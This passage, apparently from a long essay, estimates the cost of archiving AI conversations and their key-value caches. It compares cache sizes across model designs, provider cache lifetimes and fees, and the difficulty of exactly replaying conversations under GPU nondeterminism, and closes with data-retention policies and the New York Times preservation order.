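2. It multiplies the list by three sets of weights to get three shorter lists, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*.
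3. It compares the query for "she" with the key of every token so far, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high total means a close match.
4. It converts the totals into shares that add up to 1. "Grandmother" might get 0.6, "sister" 0.2 and all the other tokens 0.2 between them.
5. It mixes the values of all these tokens in those proportions and uses the mixture to update the list for "she", which goes on to the next layer.

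If *q* is the query, *k* a token's key and *d* the length of each list, the conversion in step 4 is

*share of a token = exp(q·k / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(q·k / √d) over all tokens so far*

The model uses the key and value for "she" when processing every later token, so it stores them. It can discard the query, which it uses only once. The stored keys and values never change, because the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The cache grows with every token, whether Ana typed it or the model produced it.

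Each layer makes many of these comparisons in parallel, in units that engineers call *heads*. Every head has its own query, but several heads can share one key and one value. The size of the cache depends only on the number of separate keys and values:

*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number*

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head size is the length of each. Llama 3.1 405B has 8 key-value heads of size 128 and stores each number in 2 bytes:

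2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

That is half a megabyte for about four letters of text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) applies the same formula to a conversation of 128,000 tokens and gets 66.1 gigabytes, which would fill most of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory.

A small model can have a large cache. According to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model needs about 524,000 bytes per token, slightly more than the 405-billion-parameter model, because none of the smaller model's heads share keys and values. Mistral 7B is about the same size as the small LLaMA but needs only a quarter as much, because groups of its heads share keys and values.

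### Designs that store less

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, stores a compressed list of 512 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers instead of the full keys and values, plus 64 numbers that help record the token's position. All the heads derive their keys and values from this list as needed. At 2 bytes per number, this is 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares this with 327 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, a much smaller model. DeepSeek-V3 is trained with this compression, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that it performs about as well as a model with an ordinary cache.

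DeepSeek's 2026 models also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens. About half the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro store one entry for every four tokens, and the rest store one for every 128. Each merged entry is a weighted sum, and the model learns in training how to set the weights. It also keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, so it still has full detail for the current sentence. By vLLM's calculation, a conversation of about a million tokens needs 9.62 gibibytes at 16 bits per number, compared with 83.9 for a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2. Storing most of the numbers in 8 or 4 bits roughly halves the 9.62 gibibytes, to about 5 kilobytes per token.

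DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September, shrinks the cache much further. Only four of its 40 layers produce long-term entries, and most of the other layers reuse them. Each entry takes 356 bytes at about 4 bits per number, including a short key for searching the cache. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, so the total is 3 × 356 ÷ 2 + 356 = 890 bytes per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's first model needed 437 times as much.

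The table applies these designs to a conversation as long as Ana's. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that her three weeks cost $5 of computing, so the storage budget under Bostrom and Shulman's 0.1% rule is half a cent.

| Model | Cache per token | 100,000 tokens | One copy, per year | Half a cent lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | 62 cents | 3 days |
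| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB | 8 cents | 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3 (estimate) | 25 KB, plus 217 MB in total | 2.7 GB | 3 cents | 8 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 KB | 0.5 GB | 0.6 cents | 10 months |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.09 GB | 0.1 cents | almost 5 years |
| Text only | 4 bytes | 0.0004 GB | 0.0005 cents | 1,000 years |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the cache sizes of their leading models. Like DeepSeek, they have a commercial reason to shrink the cache, since a smaller one lets each machine serve more users, but their cache sizes could be anywhere in the table's range.

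These savings come with a loss of detail. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, points out that DeepSeek-V4 represents older text only in compressed form. When Ana reached the last letter, a model of this kind would have had a less detailed version of the first one to work from. But that version would have been the model's actual state at that point, so an archive that stored it would lose nothing the instance still had.

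### States that don't grow

Some layers avoid a growing cache altogether. They keep a table of numbers of fixed size and change its contents with every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one such method, Kimi Delta Attention, which works in three steps:

1. The layer uses the key of the new token to retrieve whatever value the table currently gives for that key.
2. It subtracts the retrieved value from the new token's value.
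3. It writes the difference into the table, while older contents gradually fade.

In simplified form,

*new table = faded old table + write strength × key × (new value − retrieved value)*

If the table gives 3 for some key and the new value is 5, the layer adds 2 at full write strength. The next retrieval for that key then gives 5 instead of 3.

The table has limited room, so it can lose details. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested whether models could find facts planted in a long text. On one of the harder tests, with about 2,000 tokens of text, models with ordinary attention scored 69% to 99%, depending on the set-up, while standard models using Kimi Delta Attention scored 5% to 97%. On an easier test, the fixed-size models' scores fell from 81–100% at 2,000 tokens to 11–78% at 8,000. Modified versions did much better, so part of the weakness comes from how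 developers build and train these models.

Developers usually combine both kinds of layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 69 layers with a fixed-size state and 24 with a growing cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3 needs about 26 gigabytes at a million tokens, compared with about 2,750 gigabytes for an ordinary model with the same number of layers. The estimate assumes values for two dimensions that Moonshot AI has not published. On the same assumptions, the fixed-size state takes up about 217 megabytes, even for a conversation that has just begun.

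*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives figures for smaller models. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 needs 65,536 bytes per token plus a fixed 155 megabytes, which comes to 6.7 gigabytes for a conversation like Ana's. That is more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 60 times as many parameters.

Fixed-size states also limit what an archive can recover. An ordinary transformer's final cache still contains its earlier caches, but in Kimi K3, 69 of the layers overwrite their earlier states. Saving the states of those layers after every token of Ana's conversation would take about 22 terabytes and cost $260 a year, about 8,000 times as much as saving the end state. If she received 200 replies, saving them once per reply would take 43 gigabytes and cost 52 cents a year.

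DeepSeek-V4 falls in between, because it keeps the merged entries in its cache but discards each token's uncompressed entries once the conversation has moved on by 128 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that keeping all the uncompressed entries would take about eight times as much space as the merged ones. Ana's full record would take up roughly 4.5 gigabytes and cost about 5 cents a year to store. For this model, then, even saving every step is cheap, though Bostrom and Shulman thought doing so would be prohibitively expensive.

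### Compressing a cache afterwards

An archivist could also shrink a cache after the conversation ends. Researchers have developed many tools for shrinking caches, mainly to save GPU memory while a model is running. The tools either round the cached numbers or drop some of the entries.

KVzip (2025) has the model repeat the original text from the cache, measures how much each entry contributes, and deletes the entries that contribute little. KVzip reports caches three to four times smaller, with very little effect on question answering and retrieval. Expected Attention (2025) predicts how much future tokens will use each entry and removes the entries with the lowest predicted use.

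Some advertised savings are much larger than the real ones. *LOCKS* (2026) cites a method called SVDq, whose paper advertises 1.25 bits per number and 410-fold compression in its title, but those figures apply only to the keys. In an ordinary transformer the keys make up half the cache, so reducing them to almost nothing would only shrink Ana's 52 gigabytes to about 26.

For an archive, it also matters when the rounding happens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adapted to a 4-bit cache during the last part of its training, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only a marginal loss of performance. The model already works from 4-bit entries when people use it, so a copy of those entries is exact. If an archivist rounds a 16-bit cache to 4 bits afterwards, the result is a state that the instance never had. A continued conversation might read much the same, but a revived model could choose a different word early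 on and diverge from there.

These tools are most useful for older designs. A cache that already stores less than a kilobyte per token contains little repetition to remove, and compressing it by another factor of three would save Ana's archivist less than a tenth of a cent a year.

### How long providers keep caches

Providers keep caches for a while because reusing them saves computing. When Ana sends a new message, the service receives the whole conversation again. If the cache still exists, the service has to process only the new part. OpenAI calculates that, with caching, processing the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once. Without caching, it costs ten times as much.

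The lifetimes are short. The table covers services for software developers, and the companies' own chat products may follow different rules.

| Provider | Default lifetime | Longer option |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | At least 12 hours |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models | 5 to 10 minutes without use | Up to 24 hours |
| Google | 1 hour | Customer chooses |
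| DeepSeek | At least 72 hours | None |

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five-minute cache lifetime runs from the start of a request, so a reply that takes four minutes leaves about one minute for the next message. Each use of the cache restarts the five minutes. With OpenAI's 12-hour option, using the cache doesn't start another 12 hours, but it always guarantees at least 30 more minutes.

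Ana reopened her conversation most evenings. Under almost all of these rules, the cache would have expired by the next evening, and the servers would have built a new one from the log. Her conversation might have had 15 or more separate caches over three weeks. With DeepSeek, the cache would usually have survived from one evening to the next. Someone who thinks the thread is what matters has to decide whether the gaps between caches are important, because they occur long before anyone retires the model.

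A cache moves to slower equipment as it ages. The storage engineer Glenn Lockwood lists four places to keep it: the GPU's own memory, the main memory of the same machine, that machine's solid-state drive, and storage elsewhere on the network. The model can produce new tokens only while the cache is in GPU memory, so the other three hold the caches of conversations waiting for their next message. Microsoft says its 24-hour option moves caches to drives attached to the GPU machines when memory is full. Anthropic says that, for customers who have asked it not to retain their data, it holds caches in memory and deletes them promptly when they expire.

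DeepSeek already writes its long-term entries to solid-state drives, so archiving them would mean copying a file before the system deletes it. That file would lack the uncompressed entries for recent tokens, which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps in memory for only a few minutes. If a user returns later, the system rebuilds them from the last 128 tokens alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this rebuild is approximate but barely affects answer quality. An exact rebuild would require processing up to about 5,000 tokens (128 for each of the 40 layers). That is too slow for a busy service but easy for an archive, which could also save the few megabytes of recent entries when the conversation ends.

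### What providers charge

Keeping a cache ready for use costs far more than archiving it. Google charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour to hold a cache for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, holding a conversation as long as Ana's, 100,000 tokens, costs 45 cents an hour, or $3,942 a year. For a current Flash model, one of Google's cheaper ones, the rate is $0.50, which Google will raise to $1 in January 2027. Holding the same conversation for a year would then cost $876. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported the same $4.50 rate for the Pro model of two years ago, so this fee has not fallen as caches have shrunk.

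Anthropic and OpenAI charge for writing and reading the cache instead of by the hour. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's one-hour option costs $16 per million tokens to write and $0.20 per million to read. A user could keep a 100,000-token cache alive by sending a tiny request every hour. If each use restarts the hour, 8,760 requests at 2 cents each would cost about $175 a year, plus $1.60 for the first write. This would work only until Anthropic retired the model or the servers lost the cache.

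All these fees are hundreds or thousands of times higher than the cost of archiving. A 7-gigabyte cache in cold storage costs 8 cents a year, but retrieving it takes hours. The fees also reflect what customers will pay to avoid processing the text again, so they are poor evidence of what storage costs the provider. Anthropic cut the price of reading a cache from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, without changing the price of ordinary input. The newer model may have a smaller cache, or Anthropic may just have wanted to encourage long conversations.

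### The total for all conversations

Google is one of the few companies that publish how much text their models process. Google (2025) reported more than 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) tokens a month in October 2025, up from 980 trillion in July. *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* (2026) gives a newer figure of 3.2 quadrillion a month.

At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the caches for one quadrillion tokens would fill 70 exabytes and cost $840 million a year to store. If all other companies together process about twice as much as Google, which is only a guess, the world total is roughly 10 quadrillion tokens a month, or 120 quadrillion a year. The caches for one year's tokens would fill 8,400 exabytes and cost about $100 billion a year to store.

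That figure is much too high, because usage totals count the same text repeatedly. Willison notes that a chat program sends a full copy of the transcript with each new prompt. If a conversation has *n* exchanges of equal length, the model receives the first one *n* times, the next one *n* − 1 times, and so on. The usage total then exceeds the length of the final conversation by a factor of

*(n + 1) ÷ 2*

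Ana's 200 exchanges of 500 tokens each produce an end state of 100,000 tokens, but the service would count 10 million, so the factor is about 100. Agents that work through a long task in many small steps repeat their text in the same way. A search summary or a single translated sentence has a factor of 1.

Many conversations also begin with the same instructions from the developer. An ordinary transformer computes the same entries for the same opening, apart from small rounding differences, so an archive could store those entries once for millions of users.

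An average factor of 10 seems reasonable, though 3 or 30 would be easy to defend. It leaves 12 quadrillion distinct tokens a year, and the cost of storing one copy of their caches depends on the design:

| Cache per token | Space for one year's conversations | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 516 KB (Llama 3.1 405B) | 6,200 exabytes | $74 billion |
| 70 KB (DeepSeek-V3) | 840 exabytes | $10 billion |
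| 5 KB (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 60 exabytes | $720 million |
| 0.9 KB (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 11 exabytes | $130 million |

These are the costs of keeping one year's conversations for one year, so the bill would rise with every year added to the archive.

The upper rows would also require an unrealistic number of hard disks. The world's hard-disk makers ship very roughly 1,500 to 2,000 exabytes of capacity a year. Storing everyone's caches at 70 kilobytes per token would take about half of that, and at 516 kilobytes it would take more than three years' production for each year of conversations. Such demand would push drive prices above the reference price, given that AI data centres have already helped to double them. At 5 kilobytes per token, the archive would need 3% or 4% of yearly production, and at 0.9 kilobytes less than 1%. Even that smallest total is more than ten times the size of everything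 stored on Hugging Face.

A single company could still store many caches on a modest budget. Under Bostrom and Shulman's rule, Anthropic would have $40 million a year, which buys 3.3 exabytes at the reference price. That is enough for the caches of about 480 million conversations the length of Ana's at 70 kilobytes per token, 6.7 billion at 5 kilobytes, or 37 billion at 0.9 kilobytes. If that were not enough, the company could save only some caches, such as those of long conversations or of users who ask for it, and rely on the text for the rest.

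The future cost depends on whether usage grows faster than caches shrink. Google's monthly usage has grown nearly sevenfold, from 480 trillion tokens to 3.2 quadrillion. DeepSeek made its cache 79 times smaller per token in less than two years, between DeepSeek-V3 and V4.1-Flash. It can't repeat such a reduction many more times, because at 890 bytes per token the cache is only about 220 times as large as the text.

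## Can a conversation be rebuilt from its text?

A conversation can in principle be rebuilt from its text. Its key-value cache is calculated from the conversation's tokens and the model's weights, so anyone who has both can repeat the calculation. Ana's provider did this most evenings, when she returned to a conversation whose cache had expired. An archive could do the same decades later if it held the exact model and a complete log. Keeping enough information to re-derive the final state exactly is the third option in Bostrom and Shulman's ranking. But many logs are incomplete, and the recomputed numbers usually differ slightly from the originals.

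### What a complete log contains

The text on Ana's screen is only part of what the model received. An archivist needs every token in its original position, because a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. One missing instruction at the start would change nearly all the keys and values after it. Few providers publish what their internal logs contain, so the last column of this table is partly a guess based on what their services return to customers.

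| Part of the log | Why it matters | Usually recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens | The same text can split into tokens in several ways | Text yes, tokens often not |
| System instructions | They come first and affect everything after them | By the developer, often separately from the chat |
| Hidden reasoning | The model worked from it when answering | Perhaps by the developer; users often get only a summary |
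| Images and files | The model processes them along with the text | Usually, at least for a while |
| Tool results | A web page may have changed or disappeared since | Usually, but programs often shorten long ones |
| Memory files | The model reads them and may rewrite them | Latest version yes, earlier ones often not |
| Sampling settings and seed | Needed only to generate the answers again | Settings often, seeds rarely |
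| Model version and adapter | Different weights produce a different cache | The name yes, the exact files not always |
| Number format | It changes the rounding | Rarely alongside the conversation |

The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, which is easy to overlook. A model might generate "grandmother" as two tokens, "grand" and "mother", while the program that splits text into tokens would make it one. An archivist working from the text would then get a slightly different sequence. Storing each token's number in the model's vocabulary avoids this problem. Three bytes can distinguish more than 16 million tokens, far more than any current vocabulary contains, so the numbers take up less space than the text.

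System instructions can change without anyone noticing. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different answers in set-ups that otherwise produced identical ones. They had to hold the date constant before measuring anything else.

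Hidden reasoning is the text that many models write before they answer. Some services remove it from the context when the user sends the next message, so the log also has to record how long each piece of reasoning stayed there.

As with adapters, the model's name doesn't identify the exact version, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change the version without telling anyone. The software that runs the model also affects its output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Replaying one of those conversations on correct software would not show where the characters came from.

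The choice between the two common 16-bit number formats can change what a model writes. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared them on 100 prompts. Recomputing in 32 bits some of the scores for possible next tokens made the answers match on 22 more prompts.

### Long tasks and dropped context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long-running agent may exceed the limit many times. To make room, the program that runs the agent typically has the model summarise the work so far, then starts a new context with the summary and the latest messages. It may also delete old tool results. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and each summary cuts the context to 20,000, an agent that reads and writes 2 million tokens would go through this about ten times, and its final context would hold at most a tenth of the text.

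If an archivist gave the full transcript of such a task, all 2 million tokens, to a model that could take them, the model would not match the agent's final state. It would be in a state that no instance ever had, with details the agent had lost long before. Other transcripts contain too little, because the program saved what the user saw and left out the summaries. A complete log needs every summary and where it replaced the earlier text. Agents also hand parts of a task to other instances, which report back only their results, so each of those instances needs its own log.

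The simplest solution is to save every request exactly as the model received it. This stores the same text over and over, so Ana's 200 exchanges would come to about 10 million tokens (40 megabytes) instead of 100,000. Storing them would still cost only a twentieth of a cent a year.

Reprocessing the text doesn't by itself rebuild a cache that the operator trimmed with a tool such as KVzip. The model computed the remaining entries while the deleted tokens were still present, so those entries reflect the deleted tokens. To rebuild the trimmed cache, the archivist would have to process the full text and then repeat the deletions at the same points.

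### Why the recomputed numbers differ

The rounding that makes two training runs diverge also affects a trained model when it answers questions, because the rounded total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

The best-known explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*. Each part of the GPU can work out whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some parts idle when the batch is small. The software may then split each long sum into pieces, add up the pieces separately and combine the results. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounded total.

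Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so Ana's cache depended very slightly on how many other people were using the service at the same moment. Providers are unlikely to record that number with her conversation.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that the GPU's parallel design is not the main reason a model can give different answers to the same input, though many engineers had thought it was. Parts of a calculation on a GPU may finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations in which that order matters hardly ever occur when a language model answers a request. When the lab ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical each time.

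Mixture-of-experts models can have a larger problem. If too many tokens in a batch are assigned to the same expert, some systems send a few of them to other experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that other people's requests can therefore affect which weights process Ana's tokens. An operator could record which experts process each token. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, which picks 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers, this takes 464 bytes per token. Ana's record would be 46 megabytes and cost about 0.06 cents a year to store.

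### Replaying the text or generating it again

An archivist can *replay* a conversation by giving the model all the recorded tokens, including the ones it wrote. The text stays the same, and only the numbers in the cache can differ. The archivist could instead *regenerate* the conversation by giving the model only the user's messages and letting it write its answers again. A tiny numerical difference can then change a word, which affects everything the model writes after it.

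Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

Small differences have such large effects because two tokens are sometimes almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. In their tests across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000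 tokens.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent a model 350 requests one at a time, then sent them again on a busy server. The two answers to a request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any tokens matched after the first difference. Cooper and colleagues got different text on different kinds of GPU for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. Recording the seed doesn't prevent these differences, because a seed controls the random choice between tokens but not the rounding that comes before it (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

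An archivist who has the model's answers should therefore replay them. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a replay matches the original calculation. They had a model write a response, gave the same text to a separate copy of the software, and compared the scores for every possible next token at 384 positions. A position counted as a match only if every bit was the same. They used vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, with two versions (FA3 and Triton) of the code that compares tokens with each other.

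| Software | Llama 3.1 8B, exact matches | Gemma 3 4B, exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 53 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, repeatable mode, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, repeatable mode, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, normal | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

With normal settings, a replay almost never reproduces the original numbers exactly. Three of the four repeatable set-ups of vLLM and SGLang matched at every position for Llama, but none did for Gemma.

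The differences are usually small, however. Karvonen and colleagues replayed text with the same seed and found that the model would have chosen the recorded token more than 98% of the time. If the model wrote half of Ana's 100,000 tokens, at that rate it would choose a different token fewer than 1,000 times in a replay. The replay keeps the recorded token each time, so these differences don't build up into a different conversation.

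Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared runs that used a cache with runs that recomputed everything and found that the text differed in all 31,500 pairs. Something other than rounding was probably involved, because the gap between the two runs' predictions was about 100 times as large as in the paper's controlled test. In that test, about 1% of token choices changed at 16-bit precision and none at 32-bit, which fits the other evidence much better.

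An ordinary replay differs from the original in the last few digits, so it fails Bostrom and Shulman's third option, which requires an exact copy of the end state. It belongs in their fourth category, a very close replication. But Ana's own conversation would fail the same test, because her provider rebuilt the cache perhaps 15 times in three weeks, on whatever machines were free, and each new cache would have differed slightly from the one before. Someone who thinks the same instance continued from Monday to Tuesday has little reason to reject a replay from an archive because of rounding, though the long gap in time or the different hardware might still matter to them.

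### Making the calculation repeatable

A developer that wants exact replays has to prepare for them during the conversation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The new software was slower. On a small model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

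Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% less text per second in its repeatable mode. To make up for that, a provider would need 32% to 56% more machines, which would cost an extra $320 million to $560 million for every $1 billion it spends on answering requests. By comparison, Anthropic's entire storage budget under the 0.1% rule would be $40 million a year.

Their own system, LLM-42, is cheaper because it lets the model write at full speed and checks the result afterwards:

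1. The model produces a few dozen tokens in the normal way.
2. The system processes the same tokens again in a block of fixed size, so that the order of additions is always the same.
3. If the check produces a different token, the system keeps that token, discards everything after it and lets the model continue from there.
4. It replaces the cache entries from the first step with those from the check.

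The last step makes the design useful for an archive because the archivist can repeat the calculation that produces the final cache. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be repeatable, SGLang's repeatable mode cut the output from 931 tokens a second to 415, while LLM-42 reduced it only to 911. The gap between the two would be smaller if every request had to be repeatable.

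Qin and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove that Vosti gives the same result however the server groups requests or reuses caches. Every entry in its cache must equal the one it would get by processing the text from the beginning, which is what an archivist needs. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof depends on assumptions about the GPU and the software that translates code for it, and it holds only while the hardware, number format and software stay the same.

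Hardware will change over the decades, and more precise arithmetic is one way to deal with that. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. When Cooper and colleagues tested this method on three types of NVIDIA GPU, at most 0.51% of problems gave different text. More precision makes differences rarer but cannot eliminate them, because some pairs of tokens will always have scores closer together than the remaining error. Cooper and colleagues therefore also fixed the order of additions in the largest operations, so that every GPU performs the same steps. Only one problem in all their tests still gave different text, and they traced it to an operation they had not changed.

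To rebuild a conversation that already exists, an archivist would have to imitate the hardware it ran on. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their additions, and reproduces their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This is slow, but speed matters little for a single revival. The archivist would still need to know which GPU and software the provider used, and how large each batch was.

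It would also help to store fingerprints, short summaries of the model's internal numbers, for checking a replay. Karvonen and colleagues describe several kinds that typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, so fingerprints for Ana's whole conversation would fill at most 2 megabytes. An archivist could compare them with a new replay to check whether the weights, number format and software were right. If the provider recorded the seed, the text itself can serve as a check. Karvonen and colleagues could tell from 300 tokens of output whether a provider had secretly used a 4-bit version of a model.

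### Storing the cache or rebuilding it

Text is cheap to store. At four bytes per token, a quadrillion tokens take up 4 petabytes and cost $48,000 a year at the reference price. The earlier rough estimate was that all the world's conversations with AI systems produce 12 quadrillion distinct tokens a year. Storing one copy of that text would cost $576,000 a year, and three copies would cost $1.7 million. If the volume stayed the same for ten years and nobody deleted anything, one copy of all the text would cost about $5.8 million a year. The caches for a single year's conversations would cost $130 million to $74 billion, depending on the design.

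Attachments could easily take up more space than the text. If Ana uploaded 60 scanned letters of 2 megabytes each, they would be 300 times as large as her conversation's text, though storing them would cost only 0.14 cents a year. If attachments worldwide averaged 100 times the size of the text, the yearly bill for one copy would rise from $576,000 to about $58 million. An archive could save most of that by keeping only the reduced images that the model processed.

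A user can pay every year to store a conversation's cache or pay once to rebuild it. Storing a 7-gigabyte cache, which holds 100,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3, costs about 8 cents a year. The price of rebuilding it depends on who does the work. Anthropic charges $16 per million tokens to process text with Claude Fable 5.2 and keep the cache for an hour. For earlier models, this service cost twice as much as ordinary input, so ordinary input probably costs about $8 per million tokens, or 80 cents for Ana's conversation.

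The calculation itself costs much less than that. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, at about two operations each, so processing 100,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Comparing the tokens with each other adds roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ more at this length. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, one GPU would take about 80 seconds, which costs 4 to 5 cents at $2 an hour. This assumes the model is already loaded and running for other users.

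| | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the cache | 8 cents | 84 cents | $4.20 |
| Store the text, rebuild once at $8 per million tokens | 80 cents | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Store the text, rebuild once at the cost of the GPUs | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Store the text, never rebuild | 0.0005 cents | 0.005 cents | 0.024 cents |

Storing the cache is cheaper than recomputing it for about the first nine years at list prices, but for less than a year if recomputing is priced at the cost of the GPUs. Retrieving the cache costs about 14 cents more at Amazon's standard rate, which exceeds the GPU cost of recomputing it. Since nobody will revive most conversations, keeping only the text avoids the cost of rebuilding in nearly every case. Storing the cache makes sense mainly for someone who insists on having the original numbers.

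### Are the technical barriers minimal?

Any large developer could afford to store the text of every conversation, but that text may not include everything the model was working from. Advocates of saving every conversation are too optimistic about this when they argue that the technical barriers are minimal because conversations are just plain text. A chat history exported by a user would usually lack the system instructions and hidden reasoning, and for a long agent task it might also lack the summaries. A model given such a history could continue the conversation, but from a different state. The missing parts pass through the provider's servers, so recording them mostly requires the provider to decide to do so before they disappear.

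Rebuilding a conversation exactly is harder. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction "a tractable engineering problem", and the experiments on fixed hardware support that, but nobody has shown it for a leading commercial model running on thousands of mixed GPUs. The exact caches from past conversations are lost unless someone saved them or recorded enough about the hardware and batches to reproduce the original calculation.

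## Which conversation records may be kept, and for how long?

Developers delete most conversation logs because of user requests, contracts or privacy rules. Disk space is a minor factor, since storing a year of the world's AI conversations as text would cost only about $576,000 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI normally erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and under some business contracts the developer stores nothing after the model replies.

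### Current retention periods

The Google column gives terms the company published in 2025. The others are current.

| Type of record | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 months, or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Usually about 2 months; up to 3 years if a human reviewer saw the chat |
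| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | Up to 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
| API requests | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Zero-retention contracts | Nothing after the reply, except with the newest models | No customer content in the logs used to detect abuse | Available on its cloud platform, with conditions |

Anthropic sets no expiry date on saved chats, so a user's chats could outlast the model by years if she never deletes them. Once she deletes a chat, however, she can't recover it. At OpenAI too, neither the user nor the company's support staff can restore a deleted chat, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

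Some records last much longer than the table suggests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for chats that its automated systems flag as breaking the rules, and seven years for the scores those systems assign. Anthropic keeps feedback and the data attached to it for five years. If users allow training on their chats, it may also keep a version without identifying details for up to five years. Flagged chats may therefore outlast ordinary ones that users deleted, which would skew the set of instances available for revival.

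Business terms vary more. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but in *API and data retention* it describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for the newest models. These statements are hard to reconcile, so 30 days is best read as an upper limit. Companies on the Enterprise plan can choose how long to keep saved chats, with a minimum of 30 days, and Anthropic warns that it can't recover anything past that period. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks even under a zero-retention contract.

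Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves a transcript of each session on the user's own machine and by default deletes transcripts that have been inactive for 30 days. Users have complained about the deletions, but they can lengthen the period in the settings or copy the files elsewhere.

An employer may still have a transcript of these local sessions after the programmer's own copy is gone. Anthropic says its Compliance API, which gives companies records of how their staff use Claude, can hold the transcripts for six years by default. It doesn't capture sessions under zero retention.

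### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copied text, and the news publishers in the case worried that users who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further order of the court, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

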